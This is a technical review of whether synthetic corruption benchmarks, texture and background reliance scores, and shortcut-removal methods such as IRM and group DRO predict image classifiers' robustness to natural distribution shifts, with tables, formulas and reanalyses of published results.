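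Another reviewer questioned the choice of natural tests and wanted ObjectNet as the main example, because much of the gap between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 might come from subtle effects of rebuilding the test set. Taori and colleagues partly eased this worry in their reply. The reviewer also pointed out that the seven tests cover only some natural shifts, and that some robustness interventions do help on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and toys.

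### Real blur and artistic renditions

The ImageNet-R result came from Hendrycks and colleagues, who also put the comparison between synthetic and natural shifts to a more direct test. They collected 1,000 photographs with real blur and compared ten models' errors on them with the same models' errors on the four simulated blurs in ImageNet-C. Some of the results were:

| Model | Error on simulated blur | Error on real blur |
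|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| with added noise in training | 62% | 56.9% |
| with pretraining on more ImageNet classes | 59% | 54.8% |
| with AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| with DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| with adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |

The two tests rank the models in almost the same order. Hendrycks and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, but calculated from their table, the Pearson correlation between the two tests' errors is 0.88 across nine ResNet-50 variants. This excludes the tenth model, a ResNet-152, because its published figures are inconsistent. The partial correlation is 0.97 after controlling for each model's error on unaltered ImageNet images, so ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the agreement. Nine variants of one network are a small sample, but a useful synthetic test should produce this kind of agreement.

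However, the gains were much smaller on real photographs. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error by 20 points on simulated blur but by only 7 on real blur. Results on simulated blur were useful for ranking these models, but did not reliably predict how much a method would help on real blur.

The same pair of methods cut the error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. Taori and colleagues confirmed the benefit when they added ImageNet-R to their own comparison, measuring an effective robustness of 10.2 points for the ResNet-50 version. They found no such benefit on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The correlation between corruption robustness and robustness on ImageNet-R was 0.35 across all the non-standard models, but 0.76 among models with interventions other than adversarial training. A correlation can thus depend on which models are included as well as on the two tests.

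Hendrycks and colleagues go further than their own data when they call their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. They also trained classifiers on photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada and tested them on shopfronts in France. The error of a ResNet-50 rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and the best of four augmentation methods reduced it only to 55.4%. On a set of clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint and zoom, no method improved out-of-distribution results beyond what its in-distribution results explained.

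### Choosing corruptions that overlap less

ImageNet-C contains three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, so its average may count similar weaknesses several times. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) looked for a selection of corruptions that would better predict robustness to natural shifts. They first measured the overlap between pairs of corruptions, meaning how much training a network against one also protects it against the other.

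To compare corruptions $a$ and $b$, they train three copies of a small network: one on clean images, one on images with corruption $a$ added and one with corruption $b$ added. For each copy they calculate $R$, its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. Write $R_b^{(a)}$ for the copy trained on $a$ and tested on $b$, and $R_b^{(0)}$ for the copy trained on clean images. The overlap score is

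$$O_{a,b}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_b^{(a)}-R_b^{(0)}}{R_b^{(b)}-R_b^{(0)}}+\frac{R_a^{(b)}-R_a^{(0)}}{R_a^{(a)}-R_a^{(0)}}\right)\right\}.$$

The first fraction divides the robustness to $b$ that a network gains from training on $a$ by the robustness it gains from training on $b$ itself. The second does the same with $a$ and $b$ swapped. As an invented example, suppose the clean copy keeps 50% of its accuracy under corruption $b$, the copy trained on $b$ keeps 90%, and the copy trained on $a$ keeps 70%. The first fraction is then 20/40, or 0.5. If the second is 0.3, the overlap score is 0.4.

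Laugros and colleagues calculated this score for every pair among 40 corruptions, then used a clustering algorithm to group corruptions with similar lists of 40 scores. They increased the number of groups until the lists within a group had an average correlation above 0.5, which happened at six groups. Five were easy to interpret (spatial changes, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions), and the sixth was a mixture. To check the grouping, they measured how much accuracy 21 ImageNet models lost under each corruption. Losses under two corruptions from the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for two from different groups.

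They next built thousands of random benchmarks from these groups and compared the models' accuracy drops on them with their drops on five natural test sets. For benchmarks of six corruptions, the average correlation with the natural tests was 0.668 when the corruptions came from two groups and 0.716 when they came from all six groups. Using three corruptions from every group raised it to 0.748. Among benchmarks of 12 corruptions covering all six groups, the average fell from 0.740 when the groups were equally represented to 0.680 for the most uneven selections.

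ImageNet-Syn2Nat is a benchmark of 18 corruptions built with the best of these recipes. The table compares it with ImageNet-C and with ImageNet-P, which measures how often a model's prediction changes along a sequence of slightly altered images.

| Natural test | ImageNet-Syn2Nat | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P (range) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.726 | 0.561–0.642 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.691 | 0.437–0.565 |
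| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.713 | 0.511–0.641 |
| ObjectNet | 0.814 | 0.807–0.823 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.794 | 0.857–0.920 |
| Average | 0.748 | 0.650–0.702 |

These coefficients are far higher than those of Taori and colleagues, partly because Laugros and colleagues measured the plain drop in accuracy instead of effective robustness. They note that a fair comparison of drops needs models with similar ordinary accuracy, and state that theirs meet this condition. But their models range from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to a large network trained on Instagram pictures, and models of these kinds score 62.4% and 84.2% on ImageNet in the tests by Taori and colleagues. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNetV2 predicts that the weaker model should lose 13.3 points there and the stronger one 10.9, even if neither is more robust than its accuracy predicts. If more accurate models also lose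 less under corruption, the two drops will correlate for that reason alone.

This could explain why both older benchmarks did so well on ImageNetV2, a result that Laugros and colleagues leave unexplained. Something similar happened with video. According to Taori and colleagues, earlier work by Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between robustness to colour changes and robustness across video frames. When Taori and colleagues accounted for ordinary accuracy and used more carefully checked videos, their coefficients ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5. The comparison between selections of corruptions is more secure than the coefficients themselves because every selection was tested on the same models, though a selection could also have a higher coefficient because it tracks ordinary accuracy more closely.

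### Resemblance between the two changes

Most of these results fit the idea that a synthetic test predicts a natural shift when the two change images in similar ways. ImageNet-C's simulated blur resembles real blur, but none of its corruptions changes an image the way French architecture changes the look of a shopfront. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, propose this as a reason why Hendrycks and Taori reached opposite conclusions, but they didn't test it on natural shifts. Their experiments support a related claim, that altering the training images protects a network mainly against test corruptions that resemble the alterations.

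To measure resemblance, they took a network trained without special augmentation and recorded how an edit $t$ changes its last hidden layer, averaged over many images. Call this average change $f(t)$. The distance between a set $A$ of training edits and a corruption $c$ is then

$$d(A,c)=\min_{a\in A}\lVert f(a)-\bar f(c)\rVert,$$

where $\bar f(c)$ is the average over random instances of the corruption. The formula uses the closest edit because a few similar examples are enough. In one experiment, error on images with impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training edits contained that noise.

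Mintun and colleagues trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple image edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, the distance between the training edits and the corruption had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the network's error. An edit can resemble a corruption even when their names don't suggest it. For example, training on overlaid, shifted copies of a picture helped with motion blur because the copies look like a blur.

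They then built a benchmark of ten corruptions that are unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for a standard ResNet-50. All seven augmentation methods they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet-C. AugMix's error rose from 49.2% to 52.4%. The error of Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of noise to training images, rose from 49.3% to 56.6%, close to the standard network's 57.7% on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian's large advantage on ImageNet-C had almost vanished, and this could not have been predicted from its ImageNet-C score. Five other models that don't rely mainly on augmentation did not do consistently worse on the new benchmark.

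More recent evidence suggests that neither a corruption's name nor its appearance is a safe guide to resemblance. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They trained the networks on ordinary driving images, then tested them on simulated corruptions and on real scenes in snow, rain, fog and darkness. Average scores on the two kinds of test had a correlation of 0.759, but the individual pairs varied widely:

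| Simulated change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Scores on simulated snow predicted scores on real snow well, although the two look different to a person. Scores on simulated frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the scene, predicted scores on real fog better than scores on simulated fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, so some of the agreement may only mean that better networks do better in all conditions. The differences between pairs of simulated and real conditions are therefore more informative than the overall correlation of 0.759, on which Agnihotri and colleagues base their conclusion that simulated corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones.

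Anyone choosing a synthetic test would therefore need at least some images from the natural shift to measure how closely the test resembles it. This makes synthetic tests less convenient.

### Corruption tests on newer models

Recent work on ImageNet classifiers raises doubts about what corruption scores measure. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that large web image datasets already contain noise, blur and compression. A model trained on one may do well on ImageNet-C because it has seen these defects before. Scores on the benchmark have also levelled off.

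The replacement benchmark, LAION-C, uses six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. It separates models much better. Scores for nine models pretrained on web data had a standard deviation of about 27 points, against about 10 on other common benchmarks. But a distortion strange enough to be missing from the web is also unlike most of what happens to real photographs. If synthetic tests are predictive because they resemble natural shifts, LAION-C may predict any particular natural shift less well while better testing how models handle unfamiliar images.

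Model rankings can also change with the strength of a corruption, as they did across seven levels of altered contrast in a *CNS-Bench* experiment. ImageNet-C's usual score averages over five levels, so it can hide a different ranking at the level closest to the natural shift.

### From corruptions to planted cues

None of these studies planted a false cue in the training data, so they apply to shortcut benchmarks only by analogy. The analogy suggests that a benchmark that uses backgrounds as the false cue might help predict robustness to changes in background, but not to changes in, say, image quality.

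For a shortcut, though, resemblance also has to include how well the background predicts the label in training, because this partly determines how much a network uses the background. Waterbirds puts 95% of its training waterbirds over water, so it could be a poor guide to a natural collection where the figure is 60%, even if the pictures look alike.

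## Does measured reliance on texture or background predict accuracy on natural variants?

Researchers can test existing ImageNet classifiers on pictures with one altered cue instead of planting a shortcut in the training data. They can then directly compare each classifier's reliance on that cue with its accuracy on the natural ImageNet variants. Most of this work concerns texture, and some concerns backgrounds.

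### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked whether convolutional networks (CNNs) such as ResNet-50 recognise objects by shape or by texture. They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, all from 16 categories, and used a style-transfer algorithm to redraw the objects with textures from other categories. One of the 1,280 resulting images shows a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

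A classifier that answers "cat" follows the shape, and one that answers "elephant" follows the texture. If $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of shape and texture answers, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

Shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for a ResNet-50. The score leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so it doesn't measure how often a model recognises either one. A model with 300 shape answers and 900 texture answers has the same shape bias (25%) as a model with 30 and 90.

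Texture is a less clear-cut shortcut than background. An elephant's skin is part of the animal and usually still appears in new photographs of it, whereas the water around a gull is only part of the scene. The cue-conflict test also uses models trained in the ordinary way, with no shortcut planted in their data, and measures whether they follow texture or shape when the two conflict.

Geirhos and colleagues created a training set called Stylized ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class while the object's outline mostly survived. To check that texture was no longer predictive, they trained and tested a network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels on each dataset. The right class was among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time on ordinary ImageNet and 10.0% of the time on Stylized ImageNet. A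 normal ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylised pictures, and training on them raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%.

### Does shape bias bring robustness?

The network trained on stylised pictures was also more accurate under most distortions, such as noise and changes in contrast, but not under blur. Training on stylised and ordinary pictures together cut the error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to the network's reliance on shape, since noise, rain and snow easily spoil an object's texture but leave its shape fairly stable.

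Their evidence concerns corruptions, not natural shift. Stylising also makes texture useless while at the same time giving the network a much more varied set of pictures.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two. They trained small networks on 20 ImageNet classes, using stylised pictures and also edge maps (outlines that software extracts from photographs), which remove texture without adding variety of style. Every network then trained on ordinary photographs too, and all reached about 87% accuracy on those, so ordinary accuracy can't explain the differences below. The answers are for 100 cue-conflict images, and the shape bias is calculated from them with the formula above.

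| Special training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

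Training on edge maps more than tripled shape bias, yet accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly. The most robust network had the lowest shape bias of the five with special training. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product. They measure shape bias by counting shape answers, which ranks the edge-map network above the one trained on stylised photographs. The usual formula reverses that order. By both measures, though, the edge-map network has a far higher shape bias than the ordinary network, so it is still a counterexample to the claim that increasing shape bias improves robustness.

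### Forty-eight versions of one network

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) tests the claim more broadly, on 48 ResNet-50 models that learned only from ImageNet and differ only in how they were trained. Fifteen come from a series with adversarial training of increasing strength, twelve used image augmentation, and ten followed modern training recipes. Six first learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture. Three trained on Stylized ImageNet. The remaining two are the original ResNet-50 and a version with random, frozen filters.

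Comparing models with the same architecture removes a confounder. Suppose that vision transformers had a higher shape bias than convolutional networks and, for unrelated reasons, were also more accurate under shift. A plot of both families would show a correlation, even if raising a network's shape bias did not improve its accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper report that many correlations disappeared when they fixed the architecture.

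They sorted their tests into four groups, averaged each model's accuracy within a group, and used Spearman's coefficient to compare the averages with shape bias:

- The in-distribution group holds ImageNet, a relabelled version of it, and ImageNetV2, which most other researchers treat as a natural shift.
- The robustness group holds ImageNet-C, a second set of corruptions, and ImageNet-A.
- The concept group holds ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized ImageNet.
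- The last group is a single adversarial attack.

Shape bias fell steadily as in-distribution accuracy rose, with no significant outliers. Nine of the ten modern recipes produced the highest ImageNet accuracies, from 79.2% to 80.3%, and all ten produced shape biases of only 13 to 21%. On ImageNet-A, only models with a strong texture bias made substantial progress.

The adversarially trained models differed in that they did best at an intermediate shape bias. In one series, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose to 41.0% at a shape bias of 45%, then fell to 34.8% at 72%. Among the other models, shape bias correlated moderately with results on the concept group of out-of-distribution tests, but not with results on the rest. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that neither shape bias nor the other biases they measured can predict generalisation as a whole.

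Ordinary ImageNet accuracy was a much better predictor. Its correlation with the average of the other benchmarks was 0.79, excluding Stylized ImageNet and the adversarial attack, which did not track most of the others. Two of the remaining benchmarks are near-copies of the ImageNet test, which raises the correlation. Scores on Stylized ImageNet and ImageNet can differ widely. The network trained only on stylised pictures got 90.9% on a 16-class version of Stylized ImageNet and 60.2% on ImageNet itself.

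These correlations are with raw accuracy. Whether shape bias predicts a model's distance from the line is a harder question. The supplement to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* lists every model's scores, so the partial correlation can be calculated. The table gives Spearman coefficients calculated from those scores for all 48 models.

| Natural test | Correlation with shape bias | After controlling for ImageNet accuracy |
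|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.76 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.53 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −0.26 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet-R | −0.01 | 0.76 |

With 48 models, a correlation between about −0.3 and 0.3 could easily be chance. So shape bias adds little or nothing to the prediction on the two sets of ordinary photographs, but quite a lot on sketches and renditions. The raw correlation for ImageNet-R doesn't show this because models with a high shape bias tend to have low ImageNet accuracy, and the two effects cancel. The partial correlation for ImageNet-R is still 0.75 without the 15 adversarially trained models, so adversarial training doesn't explain the result.

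On ImageNetV2, the models again deviated too little from the trend for shape bias to predict much. All 48 are within about two points of the line that Recht and colleagues fitted in 2019, although the models' shape biases range from 13% to 81%.

The sample has limits that reanalysis can't fix. Only three of the 33 models without adversarial training have a shape bias above 50%, so the upper half of the scale consists mostly of adversarially trained networks. Those share all their other training settings, which makes them more like one experiment with a single setting varied than 15 separate models. Every training method also changes many things besides shape bias. The network that Geirhos and colleagues named Shape-ResNet, trained on stylised and ordinary pictures and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, has a shape bias of 20%, against 21% for the original ResNet-50. It still scores 2.8 points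 higher on ImageNet-R, so a higher final shape bias can't explain the gain.

### Texture shortcuts that help on some tests

Shape bias matters for renditions and not for photographs, probably because new photographs keep the old textures, while a cartoon or an embroidery replaces them. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) provides evidence for this from a different kind of measurement.

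Any picture is a sum of waves, from coarse ones that carry the broad layout to fine ones that carry detail. A frequency shortcut is a small set of these waves that is enough for a model to recognise a class. Most such sets correspond to textures.

Finding these sets of frequencies requires a search because the number of possible sets is enormous. Wang and colleagues divide the frequency spectrum into large patches, remove all but a random 60% of them from the training images, and measure how well the model recognises each class. They repeat this hundreds of times, keep the best sets for each class, and sample again from those sets using smaller patches. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remain ($0.6^6 \approx 0.047$). A full search on ImageNet takes around nine days.

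They then show the model pictures that contain only the surviving frequencies. A class counts as subject to a shortcut if the model recognises more than a chosen share of its filtered pictures. With the threshold at 10%, a ResNet-50 had 421 such classes out of 1,000. It had 33 at 50% and one, "window screen", at 90%. A smaller network, ResNet-18, recognised 66% of the normal pictures of window screens but 94% of the filtered ones, so removing the other frequencies improved its accuracy on that class.

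Wang and colleagues compared shortcut classes with the other classes in four models, two convolutional networks and two that use transformers. The results depended on the test:

- On ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C, the models did better on shortcut classes. The same was true under a simple adversarial attack.
- On ImageNet-Sketch the two kinds of class came out about level.
- On ImageNet-R, the models did worse on shortcut classes.

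The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because classes with a distinctive texture may just be easy, and the models were already better at these classes on the ordinary ImageNet test. The reversal on ImageNet-R is stronger evidence, because an easy class should stay easy unless the shift has removed what made it easy.

This comparison is between classes within a model, so it can't show that models with more frequency shortcuts are less robust. Wang and colleagues' only comparison between models suggests the opposite. A compact transformer with more shortcut classes than the ResNet-50 had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (80.6% against 80.1%) and did much better on ImageNet-C (57.7% against 48.9%). But this is a single pair of models with different architectures, the kind of comparison that Gavrikov and Keuper set out to avoid.

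### Removing one cue at a time

It is also unclear whether shape bias measures reliance on texture. Style transfer paints the new texture over the whole image, including the background, so the texture cue takes up more space than the shape cue. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures would have, without any change to the networks. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that the original images often separate the two cues poorly, which leaves some shapes and textures ambiguous.

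*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out another, more basic limit. The test shows which cue a model follows when two disagree, but not how much the model needs either one in an ordinary picture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how much models need each cue by weakening one and leaving the others mostly alone. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid mainly destroys the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts of the object. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

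| | Outline disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 kept four-fifths of its accuracy when fine texture was removed but lost nearly three-quarters when local shape was scrambled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the cue-conflict test wrongly measured this as a texture bias.

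The two tests are supposed to measure the same thing, yet they give conflicting results even about which models rely more on texture. A modern training recipe makes a ResNet-50 less dependent on texture in the suppression test, but recipes of the same family leave shape bias unchanged or lower it in Gavrikov and Keuper's cue-conflict scores.

Suppression is also an imperfect measurement. Shuffling creates hard edges between the pieces, smoothing leaves some texture behind, and some modern recipes train on pictures with missing blocks, which may prepare a network for shuffled ones. Burgert and colleagues also chose their test pictures from those that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified most confidently. They don't compare their reliance scores with accuracy under natural shift, so we don't know whether suppression would predict that accuracy any better.

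They found that networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture and those trained on medical images more on colour, which is a reason not to expect one reliance score to work in every domain. On the tissue slides where ID accuracy predicted so little, a test of colour reliance would probably be more useful than a test of shape bias.

### Backgrounds

Waterbirds tests reliance on the background, and ImageNet-9 is the closest equivalent for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The new background comes from another picture of the same class in the Mixed-Same test set, and from a picture of a random class in Mixed-Rand.

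The difference in accuracy between the two sets is the background gap. Both contain the rough edges and other traces of cutting and pasting, so the gap isolates the effect of the background's class. A comparison with the untouched pictures would mix the two effects. These are the results for five networks trained on ImageNet, in order of their ImageNet accuracy:

| ImageNet accuracy | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Accuracy on backgrounds alone |
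|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 15.7% |
| 77.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 11.9% |
| 77.6% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 17.8% |
| 78.5% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 20.7% |
| 80.0% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 20.6% |

Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on just the nine classes had larger gaps, from 13 to 22 points. They could not fully explain why. Training on finer classes shrank the gap by only 2.3 points, and using more pictures of the same classes barely changed it. The worst case is much worse than the average, since for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's.

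Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at guessing the class from the background alone (chance is 11%), but a wrong background misled them less. They had learned more about backgrounds and even more about objects. A score based on backgrounds alone would therefore rank these networks as more reliant on the shortcut. The background gap, which is how much accuracy falls when the background is wrong, ranks them as less reliant, and it is the only one of the two scores that resembles what Waterbirds measures.

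The background gap might also help predict robustness in a way that ImageNet accuracy doesn't. The second and third networks in the table differ by 0.4 points on ImageNet, but one has twice the background gap of the other. If that difference carried over to real photographs, the network with the smaller gap should lie further above the line on a natural test with unusual backgrounds. ObjectNet would be an obvious test to use because its makers controlled the backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues compare their scores with ImageNet accuracy but not with accuracy under a natural shift, and five networks would be too few to settle the question.

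### The missing comparison

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored a much larger sample of 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities, including shape bias, robustness to new kinds of image, and "object focus". Object focus measures how well a model keeps its accuracy when the background comes from another class.

A training method could raise some of these scores while lowering others. Adversarial training raised both shape bias and robustness to new kinds of image. Networks trained without labels, with only a final layer then fitted to ImageNet, also scored higher than ordinary networks on both, but lower on object focus. A test of background reliance would therefore have wrongly predicted that these networks were less robust than ordinary ones.

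However, Hesse and colleagues' robustness score combines ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch with stylised pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes, all of which remove or replace texture, so it does not test performance on natural photographs. Shape bias should look useful on these images, as it did on renditions across the 48 ResNet-50s.

They also divide accuracy on the shifted images by ordinary accuracy. This ratio still favours more accurate models, much as the plain drop in accuracy does. On ImageNetV2, for example, two of Gavrikov and Keuper's networks keep 78% and 87% of their ImageNet accuracy, yet both lie within a percentage point of the line.

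None of these studies compares models' scores on Waterbirds or Coloured MNIST with their effective robustness on natural shifts. The claim that a synthetic score identifies the more robust model therefore still lacks direct support for planted shortcuts. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning a large set of pretrained networks on Waterbirds with the same procedure and checking whether worst-group accuracy predicts the original networks' effective robustness on ObjectNet and ImageNetV2. The texture results suggest using both, because a score that predicts nothing on one natural test can predict a good deal on another.

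## Do methods that remove planted shortcuts help under natural shift?

Researchers can run the same training method on data with planted shortcuts and on data with natural shift, so there is direct evidence for methods that is lacking for individual models. The largest studies date from 2020 to 2022 and cover the methods and networks of those years. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) appear in them repeatedly. Both became known for large gains on planted shortcuts.

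### What the two methods need to know

IRM, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced together with Coloured MNIST, trains on several datasets at once and looks for features whose link to the label is the same in all of them. It chooses features $\Phi$ and a final classifier $w$ that minimise the total error, on condition that $w$ is also the best classifier for those features in each training set $e$ taken alone:

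$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'} R^e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average error on training set $e$. In Coloured MNIST, colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. The best classifier would therefore give colour a log-odds weight of $\ln 4 = 1.39$ in the first set and $\ln 9 = 2.20$ in the second, so no single $w$ is best for both. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in both sets and deserves the same weight, $\ln 3 = 1.10$, in each. A classifier that uses only shape meets the condition. In practice IRM replaces the condition with a penalty, and the user has to choose how strong to make it. Arjovsky and colleagues raised accuracy on the reversed test set from 17.1% with ERM to 66.9%.

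Group DRO minimises the error of the worst group, so a network can't make up for failures on waterbirds over land by doing well on easier groups. The method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by almost 25 points.

Each method needs extra information. IRM needs training sets in which the strength of the shortcut varies, and Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO the background of every training picture. With natural data, people often know only the source of each picture, such as the hospital or camera, and several of the comparisons below use these sources as the groups. Group DRO may be unable to remove a shortcut when the groups are sources. For example, colour predicts the label better than shape does in any mixture of the two Coloured MNIST training sets, so using colour still improves a model's accuracy however the sets are weighted.

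### A well-tuned baseline

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight specialised methods under equal conditions. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets, each divided into several domains:

- Coloured MNIST and Rotated MNIST are synthetic.
- VLCS combines four older photo collections.
- Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from different cameras.
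- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings, clip art or paintings.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time as the test set and trained networks on the rest. For each method and test domain, they trained a network with each of 20 random combinations of settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. They repeated the entire study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

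They also varied the validation data. One option was held-out pictures from the training domains, and another was pictures from the test domain, which a practitioner wouldn't have. They don't consider using test-domain pictures a valid way to compare methods. The results can be too high, because test data is used to choose the settings, or too low, because they limited how many combinations of settings they tried this way. The table gives average accuracy over all choices of test domain.

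| Dataset | Validation data | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Coloured MNIST | Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| Terra Incognita | Training domains | 47.2% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| Terra Incognita | Test domain | 52.7% | 50.9% | 53.1% |
| DomainNet | Training domains | 41.2% | 35.7% | 33.7% |
| DomainNet | Test domain | 41.6% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
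| All seven | Training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| All seven | Test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

IRM led by 11.7 points on Coloured MNIST when the validation data came from the test domain, but the lead disappeared when the validation data came from the training domains. We should expect this, because if colour is the better predictor in the validation set too, tuning will select a network that uses colour and discard the settings that made IRM work. So even on the benchmark that made it famous, IRM helped substantially only when the experimenter already had data in which the shortcut failed.

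IRM's gain on Coloured MNIST also didn't extend to the other datasets. With validation data from the test domain, IRM has a slightly higher average than ERM over all seven datasets, but only because of Coloured MNIST. Over the five datasets that don't consist of digits, ERM averages 65.3%, group DRO 63.9% and IRM 63.2%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that none of the eight methods beat ERM's overall average by more than a point, whichever validation data they used. On four of the datasets, their ERM networks also beat the best earlier results they could find for specialised methods, by 0.8 to 2 points. They credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, which they note might also improve the specialised methods. Their study is strong evidence that ERM is hard to beat on these datasets, though critics dispute whether the datasets test for shortcuts.

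Koh and colleagues got a similar result on WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that arose in actual use. IRM, group DRO and CORAL, a method that makes features from different domains statistically alike, generally failed to improve on ERM. The main exception was a dataset of online comments in which the worst results were for a small subgroup, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. Group DRO depends on labelled training examples from the group that does badly, which are available in this dataset and in Waterbirds but not when the test data come from a new hospital or camera.

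### New features and changed links

A planted shortcut changes the link between a cue and the label, while a new camera mostly introduces scenes that were not in the training data. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to measure these two kinds of change separately. *Diversity shift* means that features appear in only the training data or only the test data. *Correlation shift* means that features appear in both, but their link to the label differs. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses these terms.

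Let $p$ describe the training data, $q$ the test data, and $z$ the features that don't determine the label. If $S$ contains the values of $z$ that occur in only one dataset and $T$ those that occur in both, then

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\ \sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose red and green digits are equally common, and colour matches the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Both colours occur in both datasets, so diversity shift is 0. For each colour, each label's probability changes by 0.8, so correlation shift is 0.8. If the test digits were all blue instead, diversity shift would be 1 and correlation shift would be 0.

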